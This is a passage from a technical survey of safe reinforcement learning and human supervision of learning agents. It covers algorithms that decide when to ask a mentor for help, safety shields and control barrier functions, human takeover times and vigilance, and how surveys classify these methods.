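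The alternative is a finite *VC dimension* (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) together with smoothed inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the policies in the set can assign two actions in every combination. Suppose the mentor grips a glass gently if it is thinner than some unknown limit and firmly otherwise. A single glass can get either grip, depending on the limit, but no limit gives the thinner of two glasses a firm grip and the thicker one a gentle grip, so the VC dimension is 1.

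This simple rule has an infinite Littlestone dimension. An opponent can keep presenting a thickness between the known gentle cases and the known firm ones, and whatever the robot guesses, some limit makes the guess wrong. Smoothing prevents this by requiring each input to come from a distribution that gives any range of inputs at most 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, each thickness has at most a 10% chance of falling in any given 1% of the range, so the opponent can't keep choosing thicknesses from an ever smaller gap.

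### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The algorithm starts by choosing a finite number of policies that together approximate the whole set, and gives each the same weight. Then, in every round:

1. With a small fixed probability, it queries the mentor whatever the input is. It lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with her answer.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks at the action this policy proposes.
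3. It searches its memory for the most similar input on which the mentor took *the same action*. If even that input is too far away, it queries her, follows her answer and stores it.
4. If the input is close enough, it takes the proposed action.

The random queries keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Suppose the robot wrongly proposes a firm grip. It goes ahead only if the mentor has used a firm grip on a very similar glass, in which case local generalisation limits the added risk, whether or not the robot detects its mistake.

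Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a run of a million steps, these expressions give:

| Dimensions | Regret | Share of steps with a query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

These figures show how the guarantee scales and do not predict accident rates. The guarantee is useful only if a few numbers can describe everything relevant, because in ten dimensions, halving the regret requires a run about two million times as long. A camera image has thousands of dimensions unless some system first reduces it to a short description.

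### Irreversible MDPs

The guarantee covers only safety, and it compares the agent with the mentor on the inputs that the *agent* encounters. A robot that has locked itself in the pantry may act there exactly as the mentor would, even though the mentor would never have gone in. In an MDP, the agent's actions affect which states it reaches, so a full comparison requires running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state.

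In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) compare an agent's average reward with that of a mentor it can ask for help. They illustrate the difficulty of learning when mistakes can't be undone with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, the agent can only guess which is which. They prove that an agent with a mentor can achieve an average reward that approaches the mentor's, while the fraction of time steps on which it asks for help goes to zero, even with infinitely many states and no resets. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee.

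The proof starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that is given the correct action after every step, and converts it in three stages into one that works in irreversible MDPs. An example with a single dimension, L = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 1 shows how much is lost at each stage over a million steps.

The agent can ask for fewer answers by querying at random, with probability k/T at each step, and learning only from the steps where it queries. If the original algorithm made at most one mistake, the new one makes at most T/k on average. With k = 31,600, that bound is about 32 mistakes.

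The agent adds the distance check, which limits the risk from each mistake. With a maximum distance of 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most 0.032. The agent also makes some further queries because of the check.

The same algorithm also limits the loss of reward, and only the analysis changes. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including one where the "payoff" is the probability of reaching a particular group of states. The agent's states must therefore be distributed almost like the mentor's, so the loss of reward is at most about T times the added risk, or 32,000 out of a possible million.

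The last stage explains why the guarantee for reward is weaker. A small chance of an early mistake that traps the robot slightly lowers expected reward at every later step. These losses add up, so total regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T. Sublinear regret still requires early traps that destroy all future reward to become rare, but it doesn't on its own rule out many accidents that each lose a small, one-off amount of reward. For those, the second stage's bound on added risk matters more.

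Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Listing the representative policies takes too much computation, and the number of queries is barely sublinear when n is large. They suggest starting the agent with recorded data so it does not have to learn everything by asking.

### Pessimism about unknown worlds

Other researchers replace the distance measure with prior beliefs about how the world might work. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent with a countable, possibly infinite, list of world-models, each with a prior probability. One of them must be true. The agent updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and chooses its actions as follows:

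1. It takes the most probable world-models until together they cover a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the highest value in the *worst* of these worlds.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor would do better than the worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets her choose the action. It also does so if its own worst-case value is zero.

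Cohen and Hutter prove that in the limit the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of asking her goes to zero. Their main safety result is that, for any event E within a suitable class that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it.

The proof uses a hypothetical world identical to the real one, except that all rewards drop to zero forever once E happens. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two worlds. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never exclude this hypothetical world from those it considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

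The chance that the agent is the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/w_E, where w_E is the prior probability of the imagined world. If w_E is one in 100,000, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. The guarantee also ends once E first occurs, even if the mentor causes it. If she breaks a glass, the guarantee no longer covers the other glasses.

In this approach, the mentor only has to be someone who would not cause the catastrophe herself, whereas a person who blocks dangerous actions has to recognise them. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may avoid a complicated path to disaster without being able to recognise it. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, although one gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to favour that one.

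However, the results on reward and queries are only asymptotic, so they do not bound how long the agent may need help. The agent's calculations are also intractable except for very simple sets of world-models.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives explicit rates by assuming a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and one of them must be true. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state she must take an optimal action with at least some small probability.

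The agent periodically draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under *every* hypothesis it has not yet discarded as too improbable. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent delegates the choice to her and learns from what she does.

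Let α = 1 − γ, so that the agent's horizon, the number of steps that matter to it, is roughly 1/α. Kosoy proves that regret grows like α^(−3/4) and the number of delegations like α^(−1/4). For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these expressions are 1,000 and 10. Regret compares the agent with the best possible policy, so an agent with a safe but mediocre advisor can still approach the best achievable reward.

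The constants are much less favourable. The regret bound also grows as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses contribute a factor of 1,000. Ignoring the other constants, the horizon would have to exceed a trillion steps before the bound ruled out an agent that earned nothing.

The four results assume different kinds of knowledge:

| Work | What the agent must know | What the mentor must be like | What the agent achieves |
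|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, safety only | A learnable set of policies and the distances between inputs | Her policy is in the set, and her advice carries over to similar inputs | Added risk and the share of queries approach zero |
| Plaut and colleagues, irreversible MDPs | The same, for states | The same | Average reward approaches the mentor's |
| Cohen and Hutter | A list of world-models and mentor-models that includes the true ones | She wouldn't cause the catastrophe herself | At least the mentor's reward in the limit, and probably no unprecedented catastrophe |
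| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one | She is always safe and sometimes optimal | Average reward approaches the best possible |

A distance measure is easier for an engineer to supply than a complete list of possible worlds. But an agent with the list can in principle infer that two similar-looking situations differ greatly in danger, which it cannot infer from a distance measure that misses the difference.

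### Practical rules for asking

Robotics researchers use simpler rules that lack such guarantees. With HG-DAgger and similar methods, the human has to watch for trouble and take over. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) lets the robot request a takeover for either of two reasons.

The method judges a state *novel* when several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the human's demonstrations, propose widely varying actions. It judges a state *risky* when the robot is unlikely to complete the task from there. A learned Q-function estimates the discounted chance of success, and the risk is 1 minus that estimate. The risk test catches familiar but difficult steps, such as threading a ring over a peg. The human hands back control once the robot's proposed actions are close to hers and the estimated risk is low.

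The supervisor sets a budget, for example 1% of time steps. The system then sets each threshold so that about 1% of the states visited so far would exceed it. In a simulated task with a ring and a peg, Hoque and colleagues compared the method with several others:

| Method | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
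| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Behavioural cloning | 24 of 100 | Not tested |

ThriftyDAgger used about twice as many human actions per training episode as HG-DAgger because the human takeovers lasted longer. Its advantage was clearer when ten people each supervised three simulated robots, which completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 under HG-DAgger. The participants could also play a memory card game between requests. On a real surgical robot routing a cable, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

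Novelty plays much the same role as the distance check in the theory. But a budget limits the human's work without reducing the danger. If 5% of states are dangerous and the robot asks for help in only 1%, it must handle most of the dangerous ones without help. "Risk" here also means failing the task, so a robot that knocks over a wine glass but still completes the placement would score as safe.

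*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, by Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), describes a simpler rule called SPARQ. The robot asks when its progress worsens or has stalled for a set number of steps, provided that some of its budget remains and it has not asked too recently. The researchers tested it on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program as the expert:

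| Rule | Success | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ halved the number of questions compared with always asking, but so did asking at random. The researchers attribute this to the task being simple, with help about equally useful at any time. As a safety rule, SPARQ has the same weakness as the trigger in *UniIntervene*, since a robot can make good progress right up to an accident. Even if SPARQ detects the danger, it may be unable to ask for help because its question budget has run out or the waiting period after the last question isn't over.

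### Can an agent tell what is unfamiliar?

The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The agent only has to find the distance to the nearest relevant example, without knowing L or constructing a description of the situation itself. But that distance must reflect danger. In an example from their paper on MDPs, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would be misleading, and a suitable measure would have to place the two spots far apart. Building such a measure may take much of the medical knowledge that the agent was supposed to get by asking the expert.

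Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent notices an obvious change in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall.

The researchers let the agent ask an expert program for help when it was uncertain which action to take. This improved the agent's results, but it mostly asked at the wall, after it had already missed the coin. They then used an anomaly detector to decide when to ask, applied either to the screen or to the agent's internal representation of it. This worked somewhat better than asking when uncertain, but no better than asking at random.

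Further tests suggested that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin. Running right had always been enough during training, so the agent did not need to represent it. Such an agent represents two scenes identically if they differ only in the coin's position. If the object were a child instead of a coin, the distance between a safe situation and a deadly one could be zero in that representation, and no finite L would then satisfy local generalisation.

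*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) used 19 simulated environments to compare 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand over control to an expert. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random was among the strongest. Simple measures of the agent's confidence clearly outperformed the anomaly detector in ten environments. Handover policies trained with access to the test environment and the expert performed substantially better in ten environments, so much better rules exist than current methods can find.

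Random asking did well in these tests because the score was average reward minus a penalty for asking. It would do badly against rare catastrophes, because an agent that asks at random 10% of the time will face 90% of unexpected dangers without asking.

### Can the mentor be relied on?

The theory also assumes the mentor has a fixed policy, but a real person may answer differently when she is tired or has changed her mind. If her answers are inconsistent, no policy in the agent's set will match all of them, and the low limits on the number of mistakes no longer apply. Learning algorithms that tolerate such disagreement typically have regret of about √T, which Plaut and colleagues note is too large for their proof to give sublinear regret in MDPs.

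A consistent mentor may still be unsafe. If she avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 per step, she has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, and an agent with no regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that people should perhaps not use AI for a high-stakes task if no sufficiently safe mentor exists.

The mentor must also be available and answer in time. In these models, she always answers before the agent has to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent with no mentor that either follows an existing policy or abstains in each round. Abstaining earns zero, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar inputs have similar rewards, and the agent knows one kind of input for which the policy works.

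They show that such an agent has to be cautious from the start. If very unusual inputs are common enough, an algorithm that tries the policy in the first round regardless of the input can have infinite expected regret. But caution can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from. If every input is extremely unfamiliar, the policy may work perfectly or be disastrous, and the agent can find out only by risking disaster. If it always abstains, it may miss a reward in every round.

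Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that tries the policy only on inputs that are familiar enough, and avoids regions where its experience shows that the policy does harm. Its average regret goes to zero if all inputs come independently from the same distribution, though the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. The result also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a car at speed.

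## Human supervision and automatic safety filters in deployment

A deployed robot can't always stop and wait for an answer from its supervisor. A car, for example, keeps moving while its supervisor thinks. So at every step, some rule has to determine whether the robot executes its own action, the supervisor's, or one from an automatic safety filter.

### A rule for who acts

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany et al., 2022) describes a working robot and its supervisor as a team with a single policy. Its system, Sirius, uses the gate from HG-DAgger, which follows the human's policy while she is in control and the robot's otherwise. HG-DAgger uses the gate to collect training data, but Sirius uses it during the robot's actual work. The aim is for the robot's own policy to improve and the human's share of the steps to fall.

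A filter adds a second switch. Let a be the action that comes out of the first rule, whoever chose it. In the notation of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the robot then executes

a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise.

The safety function φ equals 1 only for actions that the engineers' method can verify as safe, and ψ supplies a verified replacement. The method may reject harmless actions, but it never accepts a dangerous one if the model behind it is correct.

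An action passes the filter only if every state it can lead to is safe and has at least one verified action. A robot that starts in such a state therefore always has a verified action. This look-ahead matters because the human veto in the Atari experiments worked only for locally avoidable catastrophes, which an agent can escape at the last moment.

### Fixed policies and policies that keep learning

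Retzlaff and colleagues note that, at deployment, developers decide whether the agent keeps a fixed policy, continues to learn, or is retrained when its environment changes. A fixed policy has a safety advantage because tests from before its release stay informative as long as the environment stays the same, and the supervisor can learn where it tends to fail. Each update to a learning policy makes both the test results and the supervisor's knowledge partly outdated.

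Sirius learns in rounds, starting with a policy cloned from a few demonstrations. The robot works under supervision while the system trains the next policy on the data recorded so far. The system sorts these data into demonstrations, interventions, ordinary robot actions, and the 15 robot actions before each intervention. Liu and colleagues treat those 15 as probable mistakes because the robot performed about 15 actions in the roughly two seconds their operator took to react.

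Each training step in class c gets the weight P*(c)/P(c), where P(c) is the class's share of the data and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Liu and colleagues set P* to one half for interventions and to zero for the steps just before them, and leave the share of demonstrations unchanged. Suppose 10% of the data are demonstrations, 10% interventions, 10% pre-intervention steps and 70% ordinary robot actions. An intervention step then has a weight of 5, a demonstration step 1 and an ordinary robot step 0.57. Pre-intervention steps have a weight of 0, whereas intervention-weighted regression trains the robot to imitate them.

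On two simulated and two real tasks, such as inserting gears, the robot and its operator together always succeeded. Without help, the robot's success rate was 8% higher than that of earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real hardware, and the operator's share of the steps fell from round to round. However, each task had only one operator, who had to watch constantly, and the experiments measured task success rather than accidents.

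### Shields

A shield is a filter that engineers compute from a formal specification before the robot starts. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate the idea with a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield takes four steps to build:

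1. An expert writes down what must never happen. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In temporal logic, one of these rules reads G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), where G means "always" and X means "one second later".
2. She describes the behaviour that matters for safety. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The heater can be left out.
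3. A program treats the problem as a game against the worst possible inflow and outflow. It marks every state that breaks a rule, then every state from which the environment can force such a state whatever the agent does, and so on until it finds no more.
4. The shield permits only actions that are certain to avoid all the marked states.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and bring the tank to its limit. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

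Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If a plumber fitted a pipe that delivered 3 litres per second, the shield would still let the valve open at 93 litres, and the tank could reach 102. Size is also a limit, because the backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game, and the number of states multiplies with each new feature. Current methods can handle billions of states, which is still too few for many real applications.

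In some environments, no action is safe in the worst case. Engineers can then set the shield to block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, but they have to decide whether the threshold applies to each action or to the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a total risk limit of 0.1, in which action A is always safe and action B fails with probability 0.1. A shield that ignores past risks could permit B every time, because the agent can still choose A from then on. An agent that chose B four times would fail with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. To enforce the limit, the shield has to track the risk already taken.

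### Control barrier functions

A shield works with a list of states, whereas a car's speed and position vary continuously. Control engineers often use a *control barrier function* h instead, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require that h never fall too fast:

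dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. Far from the edge, h may drop quickly. At the edge it may not drop at all, so the system stays in the safe set. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the proposed one that meets this condition.

*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) applies such a filter to a truck's cruise control, with h = D − 1.8v. D is the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres and v is the truck's speed in metres per second, so the truck must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind. If a is the truck's acceleration and α(h) = kh, the condition becomes

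a ≤ (v_lead − v + kh)/1.8.

Suppose k = 0.2 and both vehicles drive at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 metres, so that h = 9. The filter then limits acceleration to 1 m/s². It leaves the agent's proposal unchanged if it is 0.5 m/s² and reduces it to 1 if it is 2. If the vehicle ahead slows to 15 m/s, the limit drops to about −1.8 m/s² and the truck has to brake. In the test on a full-scale truck, the ordinary cruise controller caused a collision without the filter and behaved safely with it.

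The expert's knowledge enters through h and through the model of how the truck responds. A poor choice of h can require an action the truck cannot take. If the truck is travelling at 30 m/s, 54 metres behind a vehicle doing 5 m/s, the formula requires braking at 13.9 m/s², well beyond what ordinary brakes can deliver. The truck might still avoid a crash, but no available action satisfies the filter. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists such infeasibility among the main open problems, along with deadlock, in which the filter keeps the system safe but stops it from making progress.

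Finding h is also difficult around moving obstacles. Some filters instead search for a sequence of actions that ends in a known safe set, such as the states in which the robot is standing still. If the search fails, the robot carries out the rest of the last plan that worked. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three backup-plan filters by the states in which each one stays inactive.

### Replacing, projecting and masking

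Engineers can correct an unsafe action in three ways. Suppose the truck's agent wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² and the limit is 1:

| Method | What the truck does | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Follows a fallback, such as gentle braking, or a randomly chosen safe action | At least one verified action for every state |
| Projection | Accelerates at 1 | A measure of distance between actions, and a way to find the closest safe one |
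| Masking | Whatever the agent picks from the safe accelerations | A large set of verified actions, and access to the agent's choice |

Replacement and projection suit deployment because they also work on a finished policy. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need any information about the shield. In that case, the shield must stay on permanently, since the agent may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

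The methods also affect learning differently. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the agent explores the edge far more than the interior. Random replacement spreads exploration over all the safe actions. Masking keeps the agent's own way of exploring, but with continuous actions it can change proposals that were already safe. The version in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* rescales the whole range, so if the agent can choose between −2 and 2 and only −1 to 1 is safe, a proposal of 1 becomes 0.5.

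That paper tested all three methods with five learning algorithms on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone. None of the protected agents violated the safety rules, while unprotected ones still did after training. On the drone task, replacement earned the most reward on average and corrected the agent least often. A penalty for each correction improved results further. Both tasks were simple enough for the researchers to compute a set of safe states in advance, which is rarely so easy with a real robot.

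### How early a supervisor must notice danger

A human supervisor needs no formula for danger, but she does need time. If a vehicle travels at speed v, she takes t seconds to react and the brakes slow it by b, it stops after

vt + v²/(2b).

A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and braking at 8 m/s² takes 39 metres to stop once braking begins. The distance it covers before then depends on how quickly the driver takes over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies of drivers who took over from an automated car. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across the studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. In cases reported by manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

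| Who reacts | Reaction time | Stopping distance | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that checks 20 times per second | 0.05 s | 40 m | 1.6 s |
| Drivers in the fastest study | 0.69 s | 56 m | 2.3 s |
| Manufacturers' cases, average | 1.14 s | 68 m | 2.7 s |
| All studies, average | 2.72 s | 107 m | 4.3 s |
| Drivers in the slowest study | 19.79 s | 534 m | 21.4 s |

If an obstacle appears 80 metres ahead, the filter stops the car with 40 metres to spare. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to start braking has 12 metres left by then and hits the obstacle at about 75 km/h.

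Real cars may give much less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. The vehicles issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left the lane. A driver with an average reaction time would have begun to steer more than two seconds too late.

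### When nothing sounds an alarm

Takeover times are usually measured from the moment the car asks for help. In a silent failure, the system makes a mistake without warning, and the driver first has to notice it. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which drivers braked later after silent failures than when driving manually, and took over less well. Those busy with another task reacted more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often. Projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved their responses.

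Experiments may also make supervisors look more alert than they are in daily life. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated drive included a silent failure that put the car on course to hit a motorcycle. Commuters may go months without seeing a failure, so they have much less reason to expect one.

People struggle to stay attentive during long periods without incident. Since Mackworth's studies of people watching a simulated radar screen, researchers have repeatedly found that detection declines markedly within the first half-hour. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes this as one of the most robust findings in attention research. Training doesn't seem to prevent the decline. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a 2025 commentary, reports that trained lifeguards become significantly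 worse at detecting drowning swimmers within ten minutes, whatever their experience. It also cites a US National Transportation Safety Board analysis in which lapses of vigilance contributed to about 20% of aviation incidents, even with several crew members present.

People who only supervise a system that rarely fails also tend to become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains that when such a system fails, they may struggle to identify the cause and choose the right response. Skill at the task also matters when a person has to take over. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory best predicted whether a driver avoided a collision after taking over, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

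### Combining a person with a filter

Human supervision and automatic filters fail in different situations. The truck's filter is unaffected by fatigue, but it would not respond to a ladder sliding off the vehicle ahead unless someone had included falling objects in its model. A driver would recognise the danger at once, provided she was looking. As Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez note, a mechanism for human intervention does not by itself make an agent safe.

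Suppose a filter handles 90% of dangerous situations and an alert supervisor catches 80% of the rest. Only 2% then get through, compared with 20% if she worked alone. But the filter also removes the frequent dangers that kept her attentive. If she then catches only 30% of the remaining ones, 7% get through. The filter is still well worth having, but it helps less than it would if she stayed alert.

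Some combinations are even weaker because the same event can undermine both parts. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) reports that robots that work with people already use barrier-based filters, but that the filters' guarantees depend on assumptions about human behaviour. People and robots adapt to each other, so a policy learned from earlier demonstrations and a filter calibrated on the same kind of data can become unreliable at the same time.

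Designers also have to decide whether the supervisor can override the filter. In the switching rule above, she cannot, because the filter checks her actions too. This protects against clumsy corrections, which were common in the *Q-OIL* study. But the filter could also stop her from crossing a lane marking to avoid a child, if the specification forbids crossing it. Letting her override the filter solves that problem but removes the protection when she panics. A reasonable compromise is to let her override rules of conduct, such as lane markings, but not physical limits, such as the force a robot arm may apply to a person.

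Recent robot systems mostly combine people with learned failure detectors, which have no formal guarantee. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes *Sirius-Fleet*, which predicts anomalies while robots work and brings in a person when it predicts one. After each round, it retrains the robots' policy and the anomaly predictors on the new data. This may help with unfamiliar situations like those in which the early Road Runner Blocker failed.

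*ARMADA* (2025) describes a similar system, in which automatic failure detection lets people share control of several robots. It needed more human intervention than Sirius at first, partly because it rewinds the robot's movements after a failure. After two rounds of further training, its intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. This reduces human work, but the intervention rate excludes failures that the detector missed.

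Such systems work best when the robot can wait safely. An arm that has stopped above a table can hold still until someone is free, so a reaction time of several seconds only delays the task. A car on a motorway needs a filter that can bring it to a safe state without help. Once the car is safe, a person can take as long as she needs to work out what went wrong.

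## Published classifications of the two fields

In automated driving, for example, safe RL researchers study the filter that brakes the car, and human-in-the-loop RL researchers study the driver who supervises it. Surveys in both fields sort methods into categories, which also have to cover the other field's work. Safe RL surveys mostly classify human input as one technique for avoiding harm, while human-in-the-loop surveys mostly classify safety as one purpose of human input, so the same expert help can appear under very different headings.

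### Safe RL: the objective or the exploration

García and Fernández sort methods by what the designer changes. Some methods change the objective, so that the agent no longer simply maximises its expected return. Others keep the objective and change how the agent explores.

They divide the changed objectives into four groups. A *worst-case* criterion ranks policies by the lowest return each can produce. In an example from Heger, one policy has an expected return of 311 but can return as little as 44, while another always returns 310 (leaving out a small term common to both). The second policy is better under the worst-case criterion. A *risk-sensitive* criterion balances the return against a measure of risk, such as its variance. A *constrained* criterion sets a limit, as in a constrained MDP. The remaining group includes measures from finance, such as value at risk.

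A policy can be safe under one of these criteria and unsafe under another. García and Fernández describe a grid in which reaching a goal earns 1 and entering an error state ends the episode with no penalty. Moves go in an unintended direction 21% of the time, so every policy has the same worst case. An agent that heads straight for an error state almost always earns nothing, so its return varies no more than that of an agent heading for a goal. A limit on the probability of entering an error state would rule out this dangerous policy, but a worst-case criterion or a preference for low variance would not.

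The exploration branch contains methods that use outside knowledge and methods that steer the agent by a measure of risk. Outside knowledge comes in three forms:

- **Initial knowledge.** The winners of a 2009 helicopter-control competition started their search from neural networks that copied error-free teachers.
- **Demonstrations.** An algorithm learns a model of the helicopter from recorded flights and works out a policy offline.
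- **Teacher advice.** A human or a simple control program helps while the agent explores.

García and Fernández then divide teacher advice by who starts the exchange, the agent or the teacher. This works for a robot that asks for help and for a person who steps in, but some methods blend the two. Rosenstein and Barto's robot executes

a = k a_E + (1 − k) a_T,

where a_E is the robot's own exploratory action and a_T is the teacher's. If the robot proposes a grip of 20 newtons, the teacher suggests 5 and k is 0.2, the gripper applies 8. The robot can raise k when it is confident, and the teacher can lower it when she loses confidence in the robot. Nobody clearly starts the exchange, so the survey puts such methods in a group called "other approaches".

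The two main branches overlap as well. García and Fernández acknowledge that an agent with a different objective also explores differently, so the exploration branch strictly includes the objective branch. A single risk measure can also belong to either branch. Gehring and Precup measure how unpredictable the results of an action are, and their agent favours predictable actions. García and Fernández classify this as exploration, but note that using the same measure as a constraint would count as changing the objective.

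The scheme also has no category for a filter that protects a finished policy, although the survey's definition of safe RL includes deployment. Such a filter does not change the objective, and it cannot change the exploration, because the robot has stopped exploring.

### Safe RL: kinds of constraint

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez subdivide the constrained criterion by when its constraints apply. A *cumulative* constraint limits a total or an average, such as the energy an electric car may use before it reaches a charger. An *instantaneous* constraint must hold at every step. It is explicit if engineers can write it as a formula, like a maximum gripping force, and implicit if the system has to learn a function that checks it.

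A cumulative constraint can be equivalent to an instantaneous one. If costs are never negative, requiring the total cost to be zero with probability 1 is the same as requiring zero cost at every step.

The scheme also doesn't record where a constraint came from. Chirra and colleagues learn a cost from an evaluator's safe and unsafe labels, while other researchers write the cost by hand. If both costs have the same kind of limit, both methods belong to the same category, even though the first depends on the evaluator noticing every kind of danger.

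### Human-in-the-loop RL: forms of advice

Human-in-the-loop surveys usually start from what the person contributes. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, define advice as a signal that a teacher can give without carrying out the task herself. They divide it first by whether its meaning depends on the situation. General advice doesn't, so the teacher can give it before training. Contextual advice does, and it concerns either future actions (guidance) or past ones (feedback). For the kitchen robot, the categories might look like this:

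| Form of advice | Example |
|---|---|
| General constraint | "Never stack glasses" |
| General instruction | "If the rack is full, start the dishwasher" |
| Guidance | Suggesting two grips for the robot to choose from |
| Contextual instruction, a kind of guidance | "Close the gripper gently now" |
| Evaluative feedback | "Bad" after a rough grip |
| Corrective feedback | "You should have gripped it from the side" |

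Teachers don't always keep to these categories. Najar and Chetouani cite experiments in which teachers who could only give evaluative feedback also used it to suggest future actions. The agents learned significantly better once the teachers had a separate channel for guidance. A teacher who presses "good" may therefore be praising the last action or encouraging the next one, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two from the press alone.

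The survey also sorts methods by whether the advice changes the reward, the value function, the policy, or only the decision at that moment. A robot can add βĤ(s, a), a weighted version of TAMER's predicted rating, to its Q-values permanently, or add it only when choosing an action, without changing the stored Q-values. Najar and Chetouani call the first method value shaping and the second policy shaping, although the formula is the same. Knox and Stone tested eight ways of using such ratings, so their work appears under reward, value and policy shaping.

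One of the most useful distinctions for safety in Najar and Chetouani's survey is between advising a robot and controlling it. A robot may ignore an instruction, but a person who demonstrates a task with a joystick decides what the robot's arm does. Najar and Chetouani therefore place demonstrations at the end of their spectrum with the most human control. But they omit learning from demonstration because other surveys already cover it, so the form of input that gives people the most control has no full category of its own.

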